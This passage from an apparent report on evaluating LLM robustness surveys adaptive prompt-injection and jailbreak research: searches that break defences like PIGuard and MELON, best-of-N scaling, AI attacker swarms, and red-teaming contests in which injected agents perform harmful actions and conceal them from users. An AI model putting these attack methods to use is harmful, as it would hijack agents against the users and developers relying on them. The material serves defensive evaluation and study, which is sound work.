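Meta-SecAlign is itself a model, trained from a version of Meta's Llama. Its developers reported a 2% success rate for static attacks on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. Adding Spotlighting lowered the static rate to 1%, but the search still achieved 99% of the goals. The search achieved at least 95% of goals against every model that Nasr and colleagues combined with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, except GPT-5 Mini.

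PIGuard held up best of the filters, with the search attack succeeding between 49% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its legitimate tasks without a defence and only 39% with PIGuard, so some of the filter's apparent resistance may come from blocking a large share of all inputs. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such filters would keep their advantage if developers adjusted them to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

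The figures for the twelve defences can't be used to rank them, because the tests differed. Nasr and colleagues tested eight on AgentDojo but used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, for RPO and Circuit Breakers, and two further datasets for StruQ and Data Sentinel. Reinforcement learning's 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, for example, counts harmful answers rather than unauthorised actions. For Data Sentinel, they measured how accurately a hijacked model performed the attacker's chosen task. Accuracy was over 80%, about the same as without the defence. *PIArena* (2026) ran the same defences on several prompt injection datasets and found that even among these, results often did not carry over from one to another. Within the table, gaps of a few points also mean little with only 80 scenarios. The rise from 75% to 81% with Protect AI's detector, for example, probably does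 not mean that the detector made GPT-5 Mini easier to attack.

### Which inputs made the difference

The static attack was a fixed text, while the search made hundreds of attempts, received feedback after each one and used a capable model to write the next. The table alone can't show which of these differences mattered most.

The tests of MELON come closest to isolating the effect of the attacker's knowledge of the defence. *MELON* (2025) describes a defence that runs the agent once with the user's real request and once with a neutral request that normally requires no tools. If both runs attempt a similar action, the instruction for it probably came from the material the agent was reading, so MELON reports an attack. On Llama 3.3 70B, the success rate was 23% for the static attack, 76% for a search that knew nothing about MELON and 95% for one that knew its full design. Knowing the design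 therefore added 19 points, while the other differences between the search and the static attack added 53, so keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran the same search for injections against OpenAI's GPT-5 with two attacking models of different skill. When the injections were meant to work across many user tasks, 0.4% of attempts succeeded with GPT-5 Mini as the attacker and 4.7% with GPT-5. When the injections were tailored to one task, the rates were closer, at 2.8% and 4.5%. Some of the gap may come from refusals rather than skill, because GPT-5 Mini refused to write attacks more often.

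Newer models make the effect of attacker skill easier to see. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 16 copies of a model work together on each attack, sharing notes and their best attempts. Three smaller Gemini models failed to achieve any goal against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, so a developer who had only those models would have measured a success rate of zero. When Argon attacked another copy of itself, it achieved 13% of the goals within 150 attempts and 34% within the full budget of 320.

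Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether attackers benefit from carrying lessons from one goal to the next. Argon began with no library of past attacks and tried to hijack the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. It achieved 65% of the goals when it started afresh on each one, and 95% when it could record each success and reuse the strategy on later goals. Real attackers have this advantage, but tests that reset the attacker between goals leave it out. However, the goals were random harmless actions, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring session. A model might refuse a plainly harmful action even after an injection had diverted it, so these rates may be higher than an attacker with criminal aims would get.

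### A crowd compared with one attacker

Nasr and colleagues compared human testers with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them and the human testers on 100%. However, a scenario counted as broken by the human testers if any participant broke it, and up to about 500 people tried each one.

A pooled result like this can be high even if every attacker is weak. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of them will succeed about 95% of the time. The search, by contrast, ran only once on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues noticed that its results varied a good deal from run to run, and they expect that several independent runs would have raised its score.

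Individual scores were much closer to the search's. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants also chose how much effort to put into each scenario, so even this comparison is rough. The 100% figure is still useful for judging a defence that a community of attackers will face, especially if they share what works, but it doesn't estimate what one determined person would achieve.

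### Is the attacker too strong?

The main objection to the retest is that its attackers had almost unlimited computation. Few criminals could train their own attacking model or run hundreds of attempts against every target, and a defence that stops everyone else is worth having. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break.

The reply fairly answers the original claims. An inventor who reports an attack success rate near zero suggests that the defence stops attacks, and a single reliable attack shows that it doesn't. But the reply doesn't help someone deciding whether to install the defence, who needs to know how much more an attacker would have to spend.

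The search results include some evidence about the effort required, and it mostly weakens the objection, because breaking most of these defences took much less than unlimited computation. The median successful search against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 13 attempts. Spotlighting raised the median to 14, MELON to 20 and PIGuard to 46. The search seldom used all 800 attempts, and its success rate levelled off after 100 to 200. In one part of the human contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the share barely changed for GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting (1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it).

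The feedback was arguably less realistic than the amount of computation. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider would not normally see. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker that did not know which defence it faced, learned only how often each injection succeeded, and could revise its attack just six times. PIGuard had blocked every static attack on GPT-4o Mini, but this attacker succeeded in 28.0% of cases. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, its success rate was only 4.6%. Two of the AutoDojo researchers had helped to invent PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

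The measured attack success rate against PIGuard is 0%, 4.6%, 28% or 71%, depending on the attacker and the model. The last three figures come from studies with different models and tasks, so the attacker's resources can't explain the whole spread.

The objection has more force when the target is a stronger model. Hofer and colleagues had modest resources, and their searches took between 0.6 and 2.4 hours on average. Under 5% of their attempts on GPT-5 succeeded, although at least one attempt succeeded for 30% of the task pairs over four searches. Attacks they had developed on a small open model worked on GPT-5 in fewer than 2% of attempts. An attacker on a small budget would probably need access to the target itself, and could expect to fail most of the time.

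### Later retests and defences that held

Some developers of defences have accepted the criticism. In an updated version of their paper, Chen and colleagues write that Meta-SecAlign "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks" and cite Nasr and colleagues. Their own test with a gradient-based attack suggests that the training still helped, since the attack succeeded 47.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 98.1% against the original model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) independently retested PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign on a small open model and found that static attacks had low success rates but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time.

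The twelve defences were not a random sample, though. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because injections would be certain to fail in most of their chosen scenarios. Several defences of this general kind have since done well. They restrict what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks, so rewording an injection gives the attacker little advantage. For example, Progent allows only actions that fit rules derived from the user's request, while CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and limits what untrusted data can influence.

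Ma and colleagues tested Progent and CaMeL and found that both largely held. Their attacker succeeded against Progent in 7.7% of cases on GPT-4o Mini, compared with 52.4% with no defence. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in the share of legitimate tasks completed. Progent reduced that share by at most seven percentage points. A newer defence called ROPE also held, but several of the same researchers had designed it, so someone else should repeat the test. The attacker in all of these tests had only six revisions, so a more persistent one might do better.

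Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, independently tested Progent on a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. But an adaptive rate below the static one usually means that the adaptive attack was weak, and this one was a single handwritten template. Narisetty and colleagues say their result is consistent with out-of-band defences being harder to break but doesn't prove it, and they warn that most evidence for these defences still comes from static tests.

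Ordinary program code can also stop attacks that a model can't, if the programmer can specify exactly what to block. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in the surrounding application, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is much harder to write for jailbreaks, because a harmful answer can take countless forms.

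More inventors now run adaptive tests before they publish. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests a defence against a version of the search from Nasr and colleagues, allowing 200 attempts per scenario and then 500. Its inventors report that the defence largely held, and that the few successful attacks came from ambiguous cases rather than from a search that ended too soon. *SpanGuard* (2026) compares a newer defence with AttriGuard under two search methods. One method succeeded 12.9% of the time against SpanGuard and 9.7% against AttriGuard, while the other succeeded 0% and 19.4% of the time. Neither defence has a clear lead, because these percentages would fit a test of 31 cases, in which 9.7% is three successes and 12.9% is four.

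The inventor of a defence may also struggle to find a strong adaptive attack to test it with. Kurakin and colleagues point out that most researchers withhold their attack code for fear of misuse, and they found only one open-source adaptive attack they could reproduce. That attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's additional defences switched on, while their own method succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 attempts.

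## Experiments that vary attempts and computation

An automated attack can make thousands of similar attempts against an unchanged model, with the same goals and judge. Researchers can therefore vary only the number of attempts or the amount of computation, whereas isolating a human attacker's skill or motivation is nearly impossible. These experiments give the cleanest measurements of how attempts and computation affect a robustness figure, but only for attacks that a program can carry out.

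### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore, as before,

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 500. Every 69 additional attempts halve the chance that the attacker has not yet succeeded. To reach a chosen chance of success s, the attacker needs N = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p) attempts. At 1% per attempt, a 95% chance takes about 300 attempts.

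The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the attempts don't influence each other. This is reasonable for a program that makes fresh random changes to a request each time, but not for an attacker who reads each refusal and revises the attack, because p then changes from one attempt to the next.

### Goals that differ in difficulty

An average success rate hides differences between goals, and predictions based on it become less accurate as the number of attempts grows. If attempts succeed 2% of the time on half the goals and never on the other half, attackers achieve about 43% of the goals after 100 attempts per goal and 50%, the maximum possible, after 500. The 1% average would predict 63% and 99.3%. The error grows because attackers achieve the easy goals early, which leaves only the hard ones for later attempts.

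This slowdown is gentler in real models. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple attack that makes small random changes to a harmful request and tries again until an answer counts as harmful, with up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 goals. Against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded on 0.6% of the goals. The attack achieved 41% of them within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000, so multiplying the attempts by 100 did not quite double the success rate. The random changes also helped. After 500 attempts on text requests, the attack had achieved between 3.5 and 22 times as many goals as repeating the unaltered request, depending on the model.

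Hughes and colleagues found that, on most models, the negative logarithm of the attack success rate (ASR) per goal followed a power law in the number of attempts N, with −log(ASR) roughly equal to a × N^(−b) for some constants a and b. Once attackers have achieved most of the goals, −log(ASR) is close to the share of goals not yet achieved, so this share falls by about the same factor each time N grows tenfold. The chance of failure on a single goal falls much faster, halving with each fixed number of extra attempts.

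*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained how both patterns can hold at once. They confirmed on the same data that each individual goal follows the repeated-attempt formula. The share of goals still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over all the goals, where p is a goal's chance of being broken in one attempt. For large N, only goals with a tiny p contribute much to this average. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b only when the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). A smaller b means more very hard goals and slower progress for the attacker. This also explains why the share of unbroken goals fell faster than any power law for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The attack broke it on every goal within the permitted attempts, so there were no very hard goals to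 slow the decline.

### Extrapolating from small samples

Running ten thousand attempts at every goal takes a lot of computation, so evaluators would like to predict the result from a hundred. The obvious method, putting each goal's measured success rate into the formula, makes models look safer than they are. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts gets p = 0, so its predicted chance of being broken stays at zero however many attempts are made. Its true p could easily be 1%, which would give no successes in 100 attempts 37% of the time.

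Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating the spread of p across goals instead of each value separately. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that two numbers, α and β, describe completely. The average p is α / (α + β), and a small α puts many goals close to zero. An evaluator makes n attempts at each goal, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The share of goals unbroken after a larger number of attempts N is then approximately

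(share unbroken after n attempts) × (n / N)^α

If 23% of goals are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the formula predicts that about 10% will be unbroken after 1,000. These numbers are close to those for random text changes against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, where the method predicted an ASR per goal of 89.4% after 1,000 attempts. The naive method predicted 77.2%, and the measured ASR was 92.6%.

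Feng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two AI judges, using the same 159 goals as Hughes and colleagues. They made 10,000 attempts at each goal to measure the actual success rates, then checked how well samples of 100 attempts predicted the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. The Beta distribution passed their statistical tests in only nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many goals had success rates near 0 or 1, but the predictions were still fairly accurate.

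They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as attempts increase, so a developer who compared attacks on one attempt each could prepare for the wrong one. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a model trained to write attack text did better than random text changes on the first attempt, with fitted average success rates of roughly 27% and 15%. The random changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they led by 92.6% to 75.2%.

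When the total number of attempts is fixed, it is usually better to test more goals than to make more attempts per goal. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

Their predictions extrapolated only tenfold beyond the data, and Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the Beta distribution fails over larger extrapolations. He attacked small open models with up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 goals. The exponent b rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, so the attack kept accelerating relative to any fixed power law. Biroli's alternative model includes fewer extremely hard goals than the Beta distribution. Using data from the first 100 attempts, it predicted the share of goals still unbroken at up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of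 about 1.2. The Beta model was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one target and 2 on another.

Hughes and colleagues had seen signs of the same error. When they used the first 1,000 text attempts to forecast the results of 10,000, their average error was 4.4 percentage points, but the forecasts were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models. Extrapolation with a fixed power law may still understate the risk, though by much less than the naive method does. Biroli's evidence is limited because most of his attacks added random noise to the models' internal representation of the request, which an outsider using a chatbot can't do. The practical difference can also be small. On one of his two main targets, the predictions began to differ only after about 300 attempts, when fewer than one goal in 1,000 had not yet been achieved.

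No method of this kind can show that a goal is impossible. The Beta distribution assumes that every p is above zero, so it always predicts complete success with enough attempts. A hundred failures in a row fit p = 0 and p = 0.01% about equally well, and telling them apart would take thousands more attempts.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a developer's test requests to forecast how a model will behave across the much larger number of requests it will receive after release. It estimates how likely each test request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then uses extreme value statistics to forecast the highest probability among the larger set. The forecast depends on the test requests resembling the ones that users will send. Past usage may provide such requests for ordinary users, but an attacker deliberately sends unusual ones.

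### Attempts needed for a chosen success rate

Feng and colleagues propose reporting Budget@τ, the number of attempts per goal needed to achieve a share τ of the goals. A Budget@95% of 484 means that an attacker must be prepared to make up to 484 attempts at each goal to achieve 95% of them. This measure is easier to compare with an attacker's resources than a success rate at an arbitrary number of attempts, and it distinguishes systems that have similar success rates on the first attempt.

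Three estimates, each made from 200 attempts per goal, put the number of attempts needed for 95% success at 466, 382 and 197. The measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Errors of up to about 20% are tolerable for this purpose, but all three measured numbers were within two and a half times the sample size, so the check covered only short extrapolations.

Estimates much further out are nearly meaningless. The trained attack model achieved 75.2% of goals against GPT-4.1 mini after 1,000 attempts, with α at about 0.16. Extending its curve to 95% gives an estimate of about 22 million attempts, but changing α from 0.16 to 0.18 reduces this to 7 million. A low α favors the defender because success then grows slowly with N. Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a low α means rapid growth, but their formula implies the opposite.

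### Queries, time and computation

Attempts differ in how much effort they take. One program may send a request with a few letters changed, while another runs the target model more than a hundred times to prepare a single request. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes software tools for testing open models, therefore records three measures of effort for every attack.

The first is the number of **queries** to the model. A company that offers a model over the internet can count and limit queries, so they are a natural unit for attacks on a commercial service. Query counts leave out any work the attacker does elsewhere.

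**Wall time** is the time that passes on the clock. It matters to an attacker in a hurry but depends heavily on equipment. A thousand five-second attempts would take 83 minutes in sequence but 50 seconds if the attacker ran 100 at a time.

**Floating-point operations (FLOPs)** are the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. The count doesn't depend on the hardware, and researchers can add up the FLOPs used by the target and by any model that helps the attacker. But outsiders rarely know how many FLOPs a commercial model uses, and its customers pay by the amount of text.

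The tools in *AdversariaLLM* also measure the computation used to find an attack separately from the computation used to sample answers from the target once the attack is ready. Random text changes need almost no preparation but a great many samples, while gradient-based attacks use nearly all their computation on preparation and often sample a single answer at the end.

Attackers waste computation if they use all of it to improve a prompt before sampling answers. A prompt that succeeds 5% of the time has a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 59 samples, so an attacker can often stop improving it early and start sampling. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares different ways of dividing a fixed number of FLOPs between improving prompts and sampling answers, using five existing attacks on four open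 models. Adding samples raised the ASR per goal by up to 37 percentage points at equal computation, or achieved the same success with as little as a hundredth of the computation. It also changed the safety ranking of some models. The original tests had therefore overstated robustness, even though the attacks were sound.

The best split between improving a prompt and sampling from it depends on how the attacker plans to use the prompt. If a prompt works 5% of the time, each additional harmful answer takes 20 samples on average, while a prompt that works every time takes one. An attacker who wants a single answer should start sampling early, but one who plans to reuse or share a universal jailbreak has reason to keep improving it.

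Coding errors can affect an attack's measured success as much as the number of attempts or the amount of computation. *AdversariaLLM* corrected faults in how existing tools converted text for the model, and a gradient-based attack's measured success rose by up to 28% on some models, with the same attack, goals and target. Differences between published figures may therefore come partly from software quality.

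### Attacks compared at equal computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure computation in FLOPs to compare very different kinds of attacks. They add up the computation used to prepare the attack, generate the target's answers and run the judge, then plot the share of goals achieved against the average computation used per goal. Two curves can be compared at the same point on the computation axis to see how attackers perform with the same amount of computation.

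They tested ten open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The three attacks were a gradient-based method, an AI model that rewrites the request after each refusal, and a set of ready-made templates. Each attack had at most ten queries per goal. The table shows how much computation, in trillions of FLOPs per goal, an attack used to achieve half of 200 goals. The ASR per goal after ten queries is in brackets.

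| Target | Gradient-based | AI rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

The template attack was the cheapest in every row, and on the larger models it cost a small fraction of what the gradient-based attack did. An attacker who wants value for money has no reason to choose the most sophisticated method, so a defence that stops only expensive attacks adds little security.

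The gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the smallest one, but most of that increase comes from running a larger model rather than from greater resistance. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes roughly 14 times as much computation. On a commercial service, the provider would do that computation and the attacker would pay only the listed price.

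Rankings changed with the attacker's budget. Under AI rewriting, the ordinary Qwen3 model was harder to break than the version with extra safety training when the budget was small, but easier to break when it was larger. Rankings also depended on the attack, since the extra training made the model considerably more vulnerable to the gradient-based method. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks in ordinary language and so did not prepare the model for the strange text that gradient methods produce. Even within this one model, the budget needed to achieve half the goals varied about fivefold between types of harm, and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime.

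Ten queries is very few compared with the thousands in the best-of-N experiments, and none of the attacks adapted to a particular defence. The figures are better evidence that rankings can change than of how much effort it would take to break a current commercial model.

### AI attackers and the price of effort

Automated attacks once needed either a specialist or a lot of computation. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested whether a general-purpose model could carry them out without either. They gave four reasoning models (ones that work through a problem before answering) a single set of instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models, without further help. When asked directly, no target gave a fully harmful answer for more than about 4% of the 70 goals.

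The headline ASR of 97.14% counts a goal as achieved if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded, which happened for 68 of the 70 goals. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the goals against at least one target, but Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%, partly because it kept revealing its plan to the model it was attacking. Among the targets, attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of the goals and against Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86%, or two of the 70. The experiment shows that an attacker no longer needs much expertise to break a weakly protected model, but that the same effort may achieve very little against a better protected one.

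The relative ability of the attacker and target models explains much of this variation. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 goals, counting a goal as achieved if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and converted each score x to ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is the attacker's converted score minus the target's.

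Success followed an S-shaped curve as this gap grew. On the median curve, an attacker that scores 60% on the exam achieves about 31% of the goals against a target that also scores 60%. An attacker that scores 80% achieves about 71% against the same target. An attacker that scores 60% achieves only about 8% against a target that scores 80%. The Gemini 4 Argon results described earlier fit this pattern, since smaller Gemini models achieved none of the goals against Argon but a copy of Argon achieved some.

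A robustness figure can therefore become outdated even if the system it describes hasn't changed. When a company releases a stronger open model, anyone who can run it gains a better attacker against every older system. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems after such releases. But safety training can offset the capability gap between attacker and target. Four early Llama models resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, although later Llama models lost this advantage.

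Panfilov and colleagues use the same curve to forecast that human red teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. That forecast is much less secure, because they model a person as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8% who uses the same four methods as the AI attackers.

AI can also help to choose among known attacks, though the gain is small compared with that from extra attempts. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a fixed library of 30 attacks and allows five attempts per goal. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, trying attacks in order of their past success achieved 36% of goals with one attempt and 77% with five. Letting an AI model choose the order raised these figures to 39% and 79%. The AI's ordering helped more when a defence had made past success rates misleading. Under one such defence, it added 19 percentage points to the success rate after one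 attempt and five points after five attempts.

These studies show that AI can do work that once took skilled labour, but none of them tracks the price of the same attack over time. Individual prices do suggest that automated search can be cheap. For example, Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a run against GPT-4o that made up to 100 attempts per goal and achieved half the goals.

### From experiments to real attackers

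The repeated-attempt formula assumes that nobody stops the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and each failure carries a 5% risk that the provider detects the attack and bans the account. The chance of succeeding before a ban is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. Without bans, it would approach 100% as attempts accumulated. The attacker would need about six accounts on average, so the attack budget would have to cover new accounts. Rate limits also slow the attacker. At 100 requests a day, one account would take more than three months to make 10,000 attempts at a single goal. None of these experiments measured detection or bans, and a provider would probably notice thousands of near-copies of one harmful request more easily than most other attack patterns.

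Judge errors distort results in the opposite direction, making attacks look more successful, and repetition magnifies them. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, then 1,000 attempts at an impossible goal will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. A success rate after thousands of attempts is therefore unreliable unless someone has checked the successes. Hughes and colleagues read every answer their judge flagged. Biroli had people check a sample of answers without seeing the judges' labels, and they agreed with only 14% of one judge's flags and 79% of another's. His curves kept a similar shape under the stricter judge, but their level changed greatly, and up to 43 of the 400 goals were never broken.

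Human invention is the hardest thing to reproduce. A program that keeps drawing from one family of attacks can raise N, but this doesn't help when p is zero. A person who thinks of a new approach may raise p on many goals at once. Panfilov and colleagues point out that some effective strategies came from people rather than from automated methods. In the retest by Nasr and colleagues, the human crowd succeeded in every scenario it shared with the automated search.

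## Prize competitions

Most of the programs in those experiments drew their attacks from a few fixed families. Prize competitions add human creativity by inviting anyone to attack a set of AI systems for money. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends them for learning what dedicated adversaries can find, especially against models that already resist known attacks. However, organisers give up much of their control, because contestants decide whether to enter, which systems to attack and when to stop.

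### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests AI models, ran the Agent Red Teaming Challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers added to the prizes. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Each scenario had simulated tools and one goal, such as getting a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records. In some scenarios contestants chatted with the agent directly, and in others they hid instructions in material the agent would read.

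Contestants competed for $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) published counts for each model, which add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 attempts, an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.46% per attempt. The rate ranged from 1.47% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The ASR per goal was 100% for every model, which is unsurprising because each combination of model and goal received about 1,860 attempts on average.

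For the same contest, Zou and colleagues also report average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect attacks and 12.7% for both together. These can't be shares of all attempts, because the success rate across all attempts, 3.46%, would then have to lie between 5.7% and 27.1%. They do not explain how they calculated the averages, but there are two plausible explanations.

The 12.7% may be an unweighted average of the success rates for each goal. Contestants scored only for their first success with each goal on each model, so they had reason to leave easy goals quickly and spend most of their attempts on hard ones. If an easy goal received 100 attempts and a hard one 1,900, with 30 successes on each, attackers would succeed on 3% of all attempts, but the average of the two goals' rates would be 15.8%. Alternatively, the table may count only the attempts that contestants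 submitted for judging. In Gray Swan's next contest on this subject, counting only those attempts would alone have raised the rate from 3.2% to 12.8%.

The count of successes also includes some mistakes. Programs and AI judges made the initial decisions. Contestants could appeal a rejection, eventually to staff at the AI Security Institute, but nobody had a similar reason to appeal a success. Zou and colleagues later found attacks that satisfied the automated judges without achieving the goal. For example, one contestant earned credit for making an agent write in a forbidden language by having it repeat a single word.

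### Replaying the successful attacks

After the contest, Zou and colleagues used a stricter judge to select 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each combination of model and goal, and replayed them against 19 models. With one query per goal, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the goals, depending on the model. With ten queries, they succeeded on nearly 100% against most models, and with 100 queries, they succeeded on almost every goal against almost every model. The attacks also worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

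Contestants needed an average of 29 attempts per success, so someone reusing their collected attacks would avoid most of that effort. Zou and colleagues estimated that their experiments transferring attacks between models cost around $1,000 in computing. However, replaying attacks is a static evaluation, and Gray Swan gave the sponsoring developers the full set, which they could use in training.

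### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena offered $40,000 in prizes and limited attacks to hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The contest had 41 scenarios, but the results leave out four that the organisers used in a trial round. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

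To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and keep its final answer from revealing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 concealed it in only about 24%, which implies that it carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts. An attacker who doesn't mind the user finding out afterwards would therefore succeed about twice as often as the published rate against Gemini and about four times as often against Opus.

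Contestants achieved every goal they tried against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 13 of 37 against Opus 4.5. In an earlier contest, contestants achieved every goal against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they made far more attempts, about 2,700 per goal against the version without extended reasoning. Opus faced only about 12,000 attempts in total, or 325 per goal. With eight times as many, contestants would probably have achieved more of the goals against Opus. The goals also differed between the contests, so it is uncertain how much more robust Opus is than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

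### Why successes kept growing

Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successes grew almost in proportion to the number of attempts for all 13 models, but in the automated experiments progress slowed as attempts accumulated. The difference comes mainly from what the researchers counted. The automated experiments measured the share of goals achieved, so repeat successes on the same goal added nothing. A contest's total rises whenever another person achieves the same goal, or the same person does so with different wording. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates.

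Near-linear growth in successful attacks means that contestants did not run out of them, but they may have been exploiting the same weaknesses repeatedly. One person wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks using a single template, which worked on 21 goals and nine models. For two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes began to accumulate faster around the time such widely usable templates appeared.

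Automated attackers repeat themselves too. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on a comparison of two attack programs that found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks. Researchers trained copies of a small model on each collection and tested them with new attacks. In the worst case, the new attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. The researchers suspect that the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings. The test was small, but three of the four setups showed the same pattern.

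The success rate could also stay steady even as contestants get better with practice, because they move on from easy goals to hard ones.

### How much the best contestants did

The 50 most active people in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 11% of the total, made about 88% of the attempts. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with 79 for everyone else. The top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. The nearly equal shares suggest that persistence mattered at least as much as skill, since the leading group made far more attempts but did not have a much higher success rate per attempt. This inference is rough because the 50 people with the most attempts may not be exactly the 50 with the most successes.

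The number of participants is a poor measure of the effort behind a contest's results. If 20 of the 50 most active people had not taken part, the number of attempts would have fallen by about a third, but the number of participants would hardly have changed.

The published leaderboard of the Agent Red Teaming Challenge shows individual ability more clearly. It counts each combination of model and goal once per person, so the maximum score with all 22 models and 44 goals would be 968.

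| Rank | Scored successes | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 924 | $7,332 |
| 2 | 924 | $5,914 |
| 3 | 924 | $6,740 |
| 4 | 924 | $9,262 |
| 5 | 924 | $3,659 |
| 6 | 910 | $6,436 |
| 7 | 899 | $2,932 |
| 8 | 848 | $3,675 |
| 9 | 843 | $2,555 |
| 10 | 835 | $5,205 |

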